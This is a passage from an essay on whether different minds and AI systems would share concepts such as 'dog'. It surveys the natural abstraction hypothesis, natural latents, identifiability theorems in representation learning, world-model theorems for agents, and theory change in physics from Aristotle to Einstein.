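So "dog" is useful only to an observer that wants to know a good many things about animals. Dennett also allowed that two observers might find different patterns in the same data, one accepting more exceptions in return for a simpler description, with no further fact about which was the true one. On his account dogs are real, but another mind would not necessarily pick them out.

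David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, used Dennett's idea to defend the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, with tigers as his example. A tiger is a pattern in an enormous number of particles, and nobody could predict how it will hunt by solving the equations for those particles. Even a successful calculation would leave out the explanation that a zoologist can give in a few sentences. For Wallace, tigers exist because theories that include them explain and predict things well. Physicists reason in the same way when they treat the vibrations of a crystal as if they were particles. If Wallace is right, dogs are real for much the same reason as many of the things physicists study, although the concept "dog" applies less widely.

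### Weeds and pets

Comparing "dog" with "weed" shows what these accounts add. A weed is a plant that grows where somebody doesn't want it, so wheat is a weed in a rose bed. If the weed in one garden is poisonous, you have no reason to expect the same of the weed next door. Weeds do share some properties, because plants that survive repeated weeding tend to grow fast and produce many seeds. But gardeners cause even these properties, and there would be no weeds if people stopped caring what grew where.

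The category "pet" includes goldfish, parrots and tarantulas, which have very little anatomy in common. Still, if you know that an animal is a pet, you can predict that somebody feeds it, has probably named it and would be upset if it died. These regularities are reliable, but they are caused by the owners. The category is therefore almost essential for studying how people spend their money, though it would be no use to an observer who studied only the animals.

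A zoologist could identify dogs, including those nobody owns, from their bodies and ancestry alone. The category "dog" therefore depends less on human wishes than "pet" or "weed" does, even though most people who say "dog" are thinking of pets.

### Natural abstractions and the pixel game

None of these philosophers claimed that other minds would have to use the kinds they described, but Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis does. It starts from the observation that most details of a system make no difference at a distance. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the standard example of a gas, whose temperature matters to things around it while the positions of individual molecules do not. According to the hypothesis, most systems have short summaries of this kind, people's ordinary concepts are largely such summaries, and a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same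 ones.

Wentworth is interested in this because of AI. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* explains that if the hypothesis is true, it should be possible to translate most human concepts into the terms in which a powerful AI system thinks. If it is badly wrong, a faithful translation might be too long to fit inside the system. Wentworth thought the hypothesis was probably right, but gave perhaps a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky was basically correct to doubt it.

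In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood objects that minds will share concepts only if they are already alike in four ways. They need similar senses, since a system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". They need similar environments, since someone who has lived only on a remote island will not have the concept of a laptop. They need similar constraints, since no amount of teaching will give a tarantula the concept of Bulgaria. They also need similar goals. Honeybees have a use for the dance that tells them where to find nectar, but people understood it only after years of study.

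Harwood tests constraints and goals with a simple game. Each of the 36 squares in a 6-by-6 grid starts black or white at random. A player sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under it. After a million steps, player A scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. A program could play perfectly with 72 rules, two for each square (one for when it is white and one for when it is black). A shorter program needs only four rules, because it treats all the squares in each half alike. If the trainers penalise long programs, they will probably get the short one, which uses the concept "top half". Without that penalty, they may get the long one, which has no such concept.

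Player B has the same senses, game and penalty on length, but it scores for white squares around the outer rim and black squares in the 4-by-4 middle. It will probably learn "rim" and "middle" and ignore "top half". Since the two players differ only in their goals, Harwood concludes that shared concepts require similar goals. Once we add all four conditions, he says, the hypothesis comes dangerously close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

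The game shows that goals can determine concepts, but only in a world where nothing else could determine them. The squares start out at random and don't affect each other, so grouping them only gives a player a shorter way to write down its own goal. Animals' properties, by contrast, come in clusters before anyone has a goal, and an observer who ignores the clusters has more to remember and more to find out. We would need to know whether players with different goals would still ignore each other's concepts in a world with some structure of its own.

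A defender of the hypothesis agreed with Harwood that minds must deal with mostly the same environment, but said their senses, constraints and goals can differ. The more their senses differ, the more capable the minds must be. For example, people cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but these became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Showing that minds with different goals fail to converge would, the defender said, be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. But the goals must reward fairly general abilities, and the minds must acquire those abilities.

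The argument for this is based on how much computation reasoning takes. A mind can always do without a particular abstraction by reasoning at a lower level, in the extreme case by simulating every particle. It will then be right, but will need an enormous amount of computation. If it uses an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, it will make mistakes. The defender claims that any reasoning that is both efficient and correct uses natural abstractions. A narrow or less capable mind will use only some of them, and two such minds may use different ones.

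The pixel players have very narrow abilities, so on this view they don't count against the hypothesis. That is a fair answer to the game, but a defender could explain away any missing concept by saying that the mind was too narrow or not capable enough. One prediction in the reply is harder to explain away. Natural abstractions are supposed to form a discrete set, so we should not find minds whose concepts vary smoothly from one to the next. Harwood was attracted to a graded version, suggested by Alex Altair, in which a small change in a mind's goals changes its concepts only a little and it takes vastly different goals to change them a lot. Neither version will mean much until somebody says how to measure the distance between two sets of goals.

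Another reader proposed putting both players on one board. They would want the same colour for 18 of the squares and opposite colours for the other 18, where the other player would keep undoing player A's work. To predict which squares would be changed, player A would have to learn "rim" and "middle", even though its own goal doesn't involve them. A mind that lived among people could learn "pet" and "weed" in this way, without wanting a pet or a tidy garden. But it would get these concepts from people rather than arrive at them independently.

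### Convergence as in evolution

The 2026 essay on convergent abstraction takes a position between Wentworth's and Harwood's. It argues that different minds often reach the same concept because they face similar pressures in similar surroundings. Some of these pressures apply everywhere. For example, computation takes time and energy in any physical system, so every mind has a reason to prefer short descriptions. Describing an apple atom by atom would involve about 10²⁵ quantities, but if a mind treats the apple as one object, its position and momentum are often enough. On this view, nearly anything that models the world, including video compression software, should share the concept of solid bodies.

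Other pressures on categories depend more on the particular classifier. People think most easily about things on the scale of a metre, a second or a kilogram. Animals that rely on smell will categorize their surroundings differently from animals that rely on sight. A learner's design can matter too. Image classifiers form more human-like categories when engineers require them to give consistent answers at several resolutions. A concept may stay the same when one of these factors changes but not when another does.

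This claim is weaker than Wentworth's, since it allows that learners may agree because of something in themselves. Most of the evidence that AI models resemble one another is therefore compatible with both views. To tell the two views apart, we would have to vary the learners and see which concepts they still form.

One reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that the two views are distinct. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, and both did so because the laws of physics allow only certain ways of flying. On this reader's view, pointing to the wings and pointing to the laws are two ways of describing the same phenomenon. That seems right for wings, but less clearly so when a pressure comes from the learner, as with a preference for sight over smell, because a different learner could then be just as successful without the concept.

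In another dispute below the essay, which leads back to the ugly duckling theorem, a critic pointed out that things form clusters only relative to some choice of dimensions. For example, colours that lie close together when we record their amounts of red, green and blue may lie far apart when we record hue, saturation and lightness. If nothing makes one set of dimensions better than another, there are no natural clusters, and minds may agree only because they have similar dimensions built in.

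A defender of natural abstractions replied that clusters are not needed. Suppose we scatter dots around two centres, then smoothly stretch and bend the picture until we can no longer see any clusters. The shortest description of the dots will still include two sources, and a good enough statistician could work out which source each dot probably came from. Since the sources can still be identified after the distortion, it doesn't matter much which coordinates we started with.

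This is a better answer to Watanabe than a list of favoured properties, because it uses information that his theorem leaves out. The theorem counts every class that logic allows, regardless of how often barking, fur and a wet nose occur in the same animal. A learner can observe how often they do without first deciding which properties are important. But the learner must still be able to detect barking, fur and noses. It also needs a language for measuring the length of a description, and "grue" is a short word in some languages. The critic thought nobody had yet shown that these choices can be avoided, because showing it would have proved the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's own attempt at a proof uses what he calls natural latents.

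### Where "dog" falls on Yudkowsky's scale

In a June 2024 comment, Yudkowsky ranks concepts by how much they depend on the mind that has them. "Electron" depends least, concepts tied to action depend more, and "easy to understand" depends most. He suggests that an AI system might lack this last concept because it might have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them.

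He also suggests placing a concept on the scale by looking for a step in its definition where the boundary depends on facts about yourself. He thinks most people cannot do this because they project the boundary onto the world. Another participant in the discussion below Wentworth's post gave "appealing" as an example of a concept that depends on oneself, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples that do not. Someone objected to "marriage" because a Catholic priest and a secular neighbour may disagree about whether a couple was ever married. The disagreement comes from the standards each applies, and facts about the world do not settle it.

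By this test, "dog" belongs near "apple", towards the electron end. Whether a stray in a distant city is a dog depends on its ancestry and its body, and you could find out without consulting your own feelings or abilities. "Pet" is harder to place, because its boundary depends on people's attitudes, but an alien or an AI system could learn about those attitudes as part of its environment. "Weed" is further from the electron end if you use it for plants that you yourself want to pull up.

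However, much of what people think about dogs concerns what to do with them, such as whether to walk, train, feed or avoid them. If a mind's concept of a dog consists mainly of such thoughts, Yudkowsky would expect less agreement, even between minds that apply the word to exactly the same animals. For example, a robot that dogs could not bite and a child who is afraid of them might sort a thousand photographs identically but have quite different concepts of a dog.

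The scale also doesn't account for how widespread a thing is, so a mind much like ours could lack the concept "dog" because it had never been to Earth.

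## What can be proved about learners sharing a variable

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a learner infers to explain what it observes. For example, a doctor may infer an infection from a fever and a cough. Two learners could predict the same fevers and coughs equally well while inferring different causes, so the same predictions don't guarantee the same concepts. Several theorems give conditions under which two learners must share a variable, or at least have variables that translate into each other.

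### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis relies on short summaries of what matters at a distance. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into two conditions. Suppose that we observe two parts of a system, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if the parts are independent once we know Λ:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

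Λ then accounts for all the statistical dependence between the two parts. It satisfies redundancy if we can work it out from either part alone, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. A bicycle's colour is redundant in this sense, because we can tell it from almost any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle. A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both conditions.

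The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who divide what they observe into the same two parts and give the same probability to every combination of observations. Each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, but the two variables may be quite different. Alice can be certain that the value of Bob's variable determines the value of hers, whichever such variable he has, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

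Suppose Alice's variable equals *f*₁(*X*₁) and also *f*₂(*X*₂). Given Bob's variable, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. But these two are always equal, and equal quantities can be independent only if they are constant. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob could have used either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable has to be a function of whichever he picked, so it must be a function of each alone, which is the redundancy condition.

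If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in their labels. If only Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's may contain any amount of extra detail.

The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits (the result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty). Let *ε*₁ be the amount by which Bob's variable falls short of mediation, and let *ε*₂ be the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable for someone who has seen only one of the two parts. Then someone who knows Bob's variable has at most *ε*₁ + 2*ε*₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

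### Two batches of coin tosses

Suppose Alice and Bob each toss the same biased coin 500 times. Each can estimate the chance of heads, *p*, from their fraction of heads, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500), which is at most about 0.022. Their estimates will typically differ by no more than about 0.03. If *p* = 0.7, Alice might get 0.69 and Bob 0.71. The bias is approximately redundant because either batch of tosses gives nearly the same value. It also satisfies mediation exactly because, once we know *p*, knowing Alice's tosses doesn't help us predict Bob's.

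If Alice and Bob each toss the coin only once, Alice's estimate will be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and Bob may easily get the opposite.

No finite number of tosses reveals *p* exactly, so in their numerical example Wentworth and Lorell use a cruder variable, which is in effect whether a batch contains more heads or more tails. They assume two batches of 1,000 tosses and a coin that is equally likely to have any bias. Someone who has seen one batch then has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other. The mediation error is zero, so by the theorem someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. With one toss in each batch, the first toss would leave about 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the second. The theorem's limit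 would then be 1.84 bits, which is uninformative because a single toss has at most one bit of uncertainty.

Unlike this story, the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how likely every pair of batches is. It does not explain how they came to agree.

### Temperature, dogs and a single molecule

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. In a closed box of gas that has settled down, two well-separated chunks have the same temperature. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their average energy of motion would fix the temperature to within about five parts in a billion, so temperature is almost perfectly redundant. Collisions between molecules quickly scramble other details, so the chunks are also nearly independent once we know the temperature. Both results depend on the gas having settled down. In a room with a radiator at one end, each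 chunk of air has its own temperature, so no single temperature can serve as the latent for the whole room.

The position of one molecule fails both conditions. We can find it by examining the chunk that contains the molecule, but the other chunk gives no information about it. Knowing the position also doesn't explain why both chunks are warm. An observer who tracked every molecule could calculate the temperature, but one who knew only the temperature could not work out the positions. So the theorem gives us no reason to expect another mind to have a variable for this molecule.

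"Dog" is harder to assess, partly because we can apply the conditions to it in more than one way. One way is to take a single animal and let *X*₁ be its front half and *X*₂ its back half. Either half is usually enough to tell a dog from a cat, so "dog" roughly satisfies redundancy. A single atom is not enough, but neither is a single molecule enough to tell the temperature of a gas. "Dog" does not satisfy mediation, because even among dogs, a small head predicts short back legs and a black head predicts a black tail. To make the two halves independent, we would have to add the dog's size, colour, breed and much else, which would make the variable far more detailed than "dog".

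However, the first half of the proof requires only that Alice's variable be redundant and that Bob's satisfy mediation. If "dog" is Alice's variable, any mind that can fully explain the correlation between the front and back halves of animals must have the information that determines which animals are dogs. The same is true of "dog or cat" and "animal with a spine", so the result doesn't show that the other mind would have a separate concept for dogs.

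We could also apply the conditions to the general properties of dogs, such as how tall they usually are and how many legs they usually have. A single dog is a poor guide to these, since it may have lost a leg. But if we divide 1,000 dogs at random into two equal groups, both groups will give nearly the same averages, just as the two batches of tosses did. Once we know the general properties, we learn almost nothing more about one group from the other. The division must be random, because a group of Norwegian huskies and a group of Chilean street dogs would give different averages. Somebody also has to collect the dogs first, which requires something like the concept of a dog, whereas we can cut a box of gas in half without the concept of temperature.

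"Dog" comes closer to being a natural latent when the two parts are one animal at different times. Wentworth and Lorell consider systems in which one component stays the same while everything else gets scrambled, and they expect that component to be approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states. The energy of an isolated gas is such a component, and an animal's species is similar. If you see a dog today, it will still be a dog next year, although you can't predict where it will be standing.

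"Dog" meets the conditions less well than temperature does, but much better than the position of a molecule. The charge of the electron meets them in the same way as the bias of a coin, because separate laboratories can each measure it and get the same value. Some physical variables and some facts about everyday kinds therefore meet the conditions, but most of the fine detail of both does not. These results don't support the idea that physics is shared while everyday kinds are local, or the reverse.

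Many systems have no natural latent. The heights of fathers and sons are correlated, for example, but neither height alone determines a variable that explains the correlation. Where a natural latent does exist, the theorem applies however its values are labelled. A mind that recorded every temperature with its digits reversed would count as having the same variable as we do, although it might find it hard to see that 19 degrees is close to 20. This is a weak standard for sharing a concept, and someone who used "grue" and "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue" could satisfy it.

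We also don't know how many real minds satisfy the assumptions. A bat and a person in the same cave do not record the same observations or predict them equally well. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited memory will tend to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. They offer this intuition without proof, so the theorem does not settle the dispute over the natural abstraction hypothesis.

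### When two networks must recover the same variables

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it. Much of the work on identifiable latent variables comes from independent component analysis, or ICA, in which a learner tries to recover independent sources from mixtures. For example, two microphones each pick up a mixture of two people's voices. If the mixing is linear, so that the recordings are *x* = *As* for some matrix *A* and sources *s*, the learner can recover the voices under mild assumptions, but it cannot tell which voice to list first or how loud each one originally was.

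If sources *s* produce data *x* = *f*(*s*), and the mixing function *f* can be any smooth, invertible function, then infinitely many sets of independent sources fit the same data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) attributes this result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999).

For example, suppose the two true sources, *s*₁ and *s*₂, are independent and each follows the standard bell curve. If we plot many samples as points on a plane, they form a round cloud. We then turn every point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, like cream in stirred coffee. Each point stays at the same distance from the centre, so the cloud keeps the same distribution. The new coordinates are therefore also independent and follow the same bell curves, but each is a complicated mixture of *s*₁ and *s*₂. One learner could use the original coordinates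 and another the swirled ones, and no amount of data of this kind could distinguish the two.

This is much like the problem with "grue", and solving it also requires a further assumption. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, assume that the mixing nearly preserves distances between neighbouring points, which excludes strong swirls. They prove that a learner can then recover the sources up to a linear transformation and small errors. *Position* (2025) lists many other results of this type, for increasingly realistic settings. An engineer can choose a learner's assumptions but cannot make them true of the world.

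*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two questions that earlier researchers had often treated as one. Representations are statistically identifiable if every successful training run produces the same ones, up to some simple transformation. They are structurally identifiable if they also match the variables that generated the data. If every network learned the same swirled coordinates, their representations would be statistically but not structurally identifiable, because the networks would all agree without having recovered those variables.

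For one common type of network, a theorem from 2021 by Roeder and others establishes statistical identifiability. A network of this type turns an input *x* into a final list of numbers, *h*(*x*), and has another list, *w*, for each label. The logarithm of the probability it gives to a label is *h*(*x*) · *w*(label), minus a term that is the same for every label. When we compare two labels, the common term cancels:

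log [*P*(dog) / *P*(cat)] = *h*(*x*) · (*w*(dog) − *w*(cat)).

If a second network, with lists *h*′ and *w*′, gives exactly the same probabilities, then

*h*(*x*) · (*w*(dog) − *w*(cat)) = *h*′(*x*) · (*w*′(dog) − *w*′(cat)),

and the same holds for every other pair of labels. If the lists have *D* numbers and the labels are varied enough to give *D* independent equations, we can solve them and get *h*(*x*) = *M* *h*′(*x*), where *M* is the same table of numbers for every input. The networks' representations can therefore differ only by an invertible linear transformation. The theorem covers language models too, with possible next words as the labels.

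A linear transformation can still change which things are most similar, if we judge similarity by distance. Suppose one network puts a dog at the point (0, 0), a wolf at (1, 0) and a chair at (0, 3), so the dog is closer to the wolf than to the chair. A second network multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and adjusts its label lists to compensate. It makes identical predictions, but its dog is 10 units from the wolf and only 3 from the chair.

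Other results narrow the difference to rotations and reflections, which preserve distances. One applies to contrastive learning, a kind of training without human labels in which a network learns to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. The theorem requires the alterations to spread equally in every direction in the space of the true latent variables. Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can check this without already knowing the true variables.

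Their own theorem extends to the middle layers of a network. It limits how much these layers can differ between training runs, apart from a rotation or reflection, and the limit depends on how strongly the later layers stretch or squeeze distances. Independent component analysis (ICA) can then remove most of the remaining freedom, leaving only the order and signs of the variables undetermined. In a test on a large network trained on microscope images of cells, ICA separated real biological differences from differences between experimental batches. This suggests the method can find variables scientists care about, although the scientists had to say which variables those were.

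All of these theorems assume unlimited data, and the basic ones assume a perfect fit. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) explains why a nearly perfect fit may not be enough. Suppose two networks both give "dog" a probability of almost 1 for the same photograph. One gives "wolf" a probability of one in a million and "chair" one in a trillion, while the other reverses these. By the usual measure, their predictions differ by only about 0.00002 bits. But the equations above depend on ratios of probabilities, however small the probabilities are, and the ratio of "wolf" to "chair" differs between the networks by a factor of a trillion. So two excellent classifiers may have quite different representations.

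The theorems also assume that the learners have the same data and the same task. If people chose the labels, both networks were given the human category "dog", so their agreement about dogs does not show whether a mind that was never given the category would form it. Networks trained on images without labels share less human input, but people still supplied the images. The mathematics does not depend on whether a variable belongs to physics or to everyday life.

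### What a competent agent has to know

Theorems about agents start with what a system can do instead of how well it predicts a fixed set of data. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can see. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. They prove that if the agent is good enough at achieving goals with many steps, we can work out these probabilities from its choices alone, and in that sense the agent contains a model of its world.

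The proof works by offering an agent, such as a robot, a series of bets. Suppose a gate opens with probability *P* whenever the robot pushes it. The robot achieves its goal if it presses a red button and the gate then opens at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the gate opens more than *k* times. A competent robot will press the button for the likelier outcome. We repeat this for every *k* from 0 to 100 and note where the robot switches from blue to red. If it switches at about *k* = 70, the gate must open about 70% of the time. We learn this from the robot's choices alone, so the robot must somehow have had the information.

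If the agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − *δ* times the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

With *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, this is about 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them, but as they learned to handle longer goals, the average error still shrank at about the same rate.

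The result does not cover agents that care only about the next step. Suppose one door opens 90% of the time and another 20%. An agent that wants to get through immediately will choose the first door, but it would choose the same door if the figures were 60% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect short-sighted agent need not reveal anything about the probability of a particular transition. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room comfortable without any information about how fast the room loses heat.

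An earlier theorem concerns changed conditions instead of varied goals. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that keeps making good decisions when somebody interferes with its surroundings must have learned which things cause which. For example, an agent can predict storms from an untouched barometer whether it thinks that low pressure causes both the reading and the storm or that the reading causes the storm. If somebody pushes the needle down by hand, only an agent with the first belief will keep making good predictions. Richens and Everitt's own example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. To assess them without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

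This theorem requires the agent to cope with a very wide range of interference, affecting every relevant variable in its environment. The agent must also know what has changed, and its decisions must not alter the environment. If those decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, we can recover only an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causes. An agent that copes with fewer changes may know correspondingly less. For example, an agent can predict the weather from a barometer without a correct causal model if nobody ever tampers with the barometer.

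*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result about goals to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state of the world. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states, and an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If we instead state the goals in terms of what the agent can observe, it may no longer need to know the underlying world. This second case seems closer to that of real animals, which learn from what they can sense.

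*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, and considers what an agent must remember to achieve it. Suppose an agent sees an animal at the edge of a field at dusk and bets on whether it will come when called. If the animal barked earlier, it will come 90% of the time, and if it howled, only 10% of the time. An agent that has forgotten which sound it heard has to bet the same way in both cases, so it will win about half its bets instead of 90%. To do well, it must keep the two cases apart in its memory, unless no bet ever depends on the difference.

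Nayebi uses this to prove that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same set of bets, and neither remembers any distinction the bets do not require, then their memory states correspond one to one, although the labels may differ. This makes precise a point from the discussion of Harwood's two pixel players, who had different goals and therefore faced different tests. The assumption that neither agent remembers anything unnecessary is very strong, and people certainly violate it. Without it, both agents must still make the distinctions the bets require, but either may make any number of others.

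None of these theorems explains where an agent's categories come from. Richens and colleagues assume a list of possible states and describe the agent's goals in terms of it. We can recover what the agent has learned about a dog's movements if the states are "the dog is in the garden" and "the dog is in the house", or something about particles if the states are arrangements of particles. The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains this information, but it doesn't show that the agent has an internal representation of a dog or uses one to plan.

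What an agent must learn therefore depends on what it has to do, and this applies to physics as well as to everyday kinds such as dogs. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with limited foresight or some tolerance for failure need not learn about very rare events. It can presumably also ignore very small effects. Einstein's corrections to Newton's theory are too small to matter when throwing a ball in a park, so an agent could master every game played there without them. It would have more trouble if it could not predict which animals were likely to chase the ball. An agent that ran a satellite navigation system would need the corrections but might never encounter a dog.

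## What changed and what lasted in physics and in the concept of a dog

People have written about falling stones and about dogs for more than two thousand years, so we can check how much of each concept has lasted.

### Motion and gravity

Aristotle distinguished natural from violent motion. In his account, a stone falls naturally because earthy things belong at the centre of the cosmos, and flames rise because fire belongs higher up. If you throw the stone upwards, its motion is violent and soon stops. Above the Moon, everything consists of a fifth substance that naturally moves in circles.

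Aristotle also held that heavy things fall faster than light ones, and that the same thing falls faster through a thinner medium. The physicist Rovelli (2013), in *Aristotle's Physics*, reads this as a rule that speed is proportional to *W*/*ρ*, where *W* is the body's weight and *ρ* is the density of the medium. He then works out what Newton's laws imply for a body falling through air or water. The fluid resists with a force of about *Cρv*², where *C* depends on the body's size and shape, so the body speeds up only until this force balances its weight. From then on it falls at a steady speed,

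*v* = √(*W*/(*Cρ*)).

Suppose two balls have the same size and shape, but one weighs four times as much. Once both are falling at a steady speed, the heavier one falls four times as fast according to Aristotle's rule and twice as fast according to Newton's laws. Rovelli concludes that Aristotle's physics approximates Newton's in the same technical sense in which Newton's approximates Einstein's. That seems generous, since the rule is wrong by a factor of two even in this simple case. But Aristotle was right about the direction of each effect in the surroundings where people live.

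*Special relativity as the limit of an Aristotelian universal friction theory* (2014) describes a deeper difference. For Aristotle, a force determines a body's velocity, while for Newton it determines the acceleration, the rate at which velocity changes. In a mathematical version of Aristotle's mechanics, you can therefore predict a body's path from its position and the forces on it, whereas in Newton's you also need its current velocity. A small ball sinking through honey behaves almost as Aristotle thought, because friction quickly removes any velocity other than the one set by the force pulling it down. *Is General Relativity a (partial) Return of Aristotelian Physics?* (2016) adds that acceleration mattered little in daily life in Aristotle's time.

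Newton dropped the natural places, the fifth substance and the boundary at the Moon. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as we are, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards us at 9.8/60², or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The size and period of its orbit give the same figure. Newton kept the distinction between what a body does by itself and what it does when something acts on it. For him, though, a body left alone moves in a straight line at constant speed, so falling became a forced motion. Rovelli regards the shared distinction as a real inheritance from Aristotle, but one of his referees thought it was only an analogy.

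Einstein dropped the force of gravity, absolute time, and the idea that gravity acts instantly across any distance. Newton's equations survived as an approximation. In relativity, a body's momentum is *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) instead of *mv*, where *c* is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the Earth's speed around the Sun, the two formulas differ by about 5 parts in a billion. At nine tenths of the speed of light, Einstein's value is 2.3 times Newton's.

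Mercury's orbit reveals another difference. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, by about 574 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Newton's theory accounts for 531 of these. The remaining 43 would take more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. Astronomers looked for an undiscovered planet that might be responsible, since the same reasoning had led them to Neptune, but they never found one. General relativity adds

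6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

radians per orbit, where *M* is the Sun's mass, *a* is half the length of the orbit and *e* measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.10 arcseconds. Mercury goes around the Sun 415 times a century, which gives the missing 43.

### Light with and without an ether

In the 1820s the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects. He treated light as a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid that supposedly filled all of space. For light that hits the surface straight on, his equations give the reflected fraction as

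*R* = ((*n*₁ − *n*₂)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂))²,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the refractive indices of the two materials, which measure how much each one slows light down. Air has an index of about 1 and glass about 1.5, so *R* = (0.5/2.5)² = 0.04, and the glass reflects 4% of the light.

In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell described light as a wave in electric and magnetic fields. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz derived Fresnel's equations from Maxwell's theory in 1875, and they still give 4% for the share of light that glass reflects when the light hits it head-on. Both theories also imply that at an angle of about 56° the glass reflects none of the light that vibrates in one particular direction.

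Physicists therefore kept the equations and eventually dropped the solid. Maxwell still thought of the field as a state of an ether, and most physicists gave up the ether only after Einstein's work of 1905. Fresnel's derivation had made little use of the solid. It ignored vibrations at right angles to the surface, which a theory of a real elastic solid would have had to include.

### Whether success is a sign of truth

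The philosopher Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, used cases like Fresnel's success with a nonexistent substance to argue against the view that successive theories approach the truth. His list of successful but false theories also includes those of the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston (a substance that chemists thought burning things gave off) and caloric (a fluid thought to be heat). He guessed that for every successful theory whose central terms refer to something real, we could find six successful theories whose central terms do not. If the central terms of successful theories usually turn out to refer to nothing real, we should expect the same of ours.

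Critics say that arguments like Laudan's rest on an unrepresentative sample of theories. Moti Mizrahi collected 124 theories and picked 40 at random. Scientists had abandoned only 15% of the 40 and still accepted 72%. Ludwig Fahrbach noted that the number of scientific papers has doubled every 15 to 20 years, and estimated from this that the theories used in such arguments came from the first 5% of all scientific work. Brad Wray replied that someone could have made the same argument in 1890 or 1950, shortly before scientists abandoned theories that were then recent. Mizrahi's figures have a similar weakness, because scientists may later abandon theories they accept now.

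Peter Lewis made a different objection, based on probability. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 theories are true and all 20 are successful, while 5% of the false ones are successful too. Then 49 false theories succeed, and only 20 of the 69 successful theories are true. Success is still good evidence, because it raises the chance that a theory is true from 2% to 29%. If half the theories were true to begin with, success would raise the chance from 50% to 95%. A historian who finds many successful but false theories may therefore have learned only that true theories used to be rare. Nobody knows what proportion of theories are true now.

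Other philosophers, including Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, defend only the parts of a theory that contributed to its success. The solid ether did little to help Fresnel predict the 4%, so losing it should not worry us. Kyle Stanford suspects that this defence is circular. We judge which parts of an old theory were true by whether they survive in ours, and we may be judging which parts contributed to its success in the same way. Psillos answers with the case of Mercury. Einstein did not need to assume general relativity to see that Newton's law of attraction explained 531 of the arcseconds, and he then required his own theory to recover that law as a limiting case.

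That answer is convincing for gravity, where physicists could calculate how much each assumption contributed. We learn less from it about which concepts will last, because the assumptions that contribute most may be very abstract.

### Structure and Newman's objection

John Worrall proposed in 1989 that structure survives when theories change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), Worrall thought Maxwell had kept the form of Fresnel's theory as well as its correct predictions, but nothing else. Henri Poincaré had said much the same in 1900, arguing that the equations express relations between things and that it matters little that we once called one of those things motion and now call it electric current.

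Worrall's view also fits theories with less mathematics. Chemists who believed in phlogiston already classed burning, breathing and heating a metal until it turns to powder as one kind of process, and smelting ore as its reverse. When Antoine Lavoisier replaced phlogiston with oxygen, he explained these processes as taking in a substance rather than releasing one, but he kept the relations between them.

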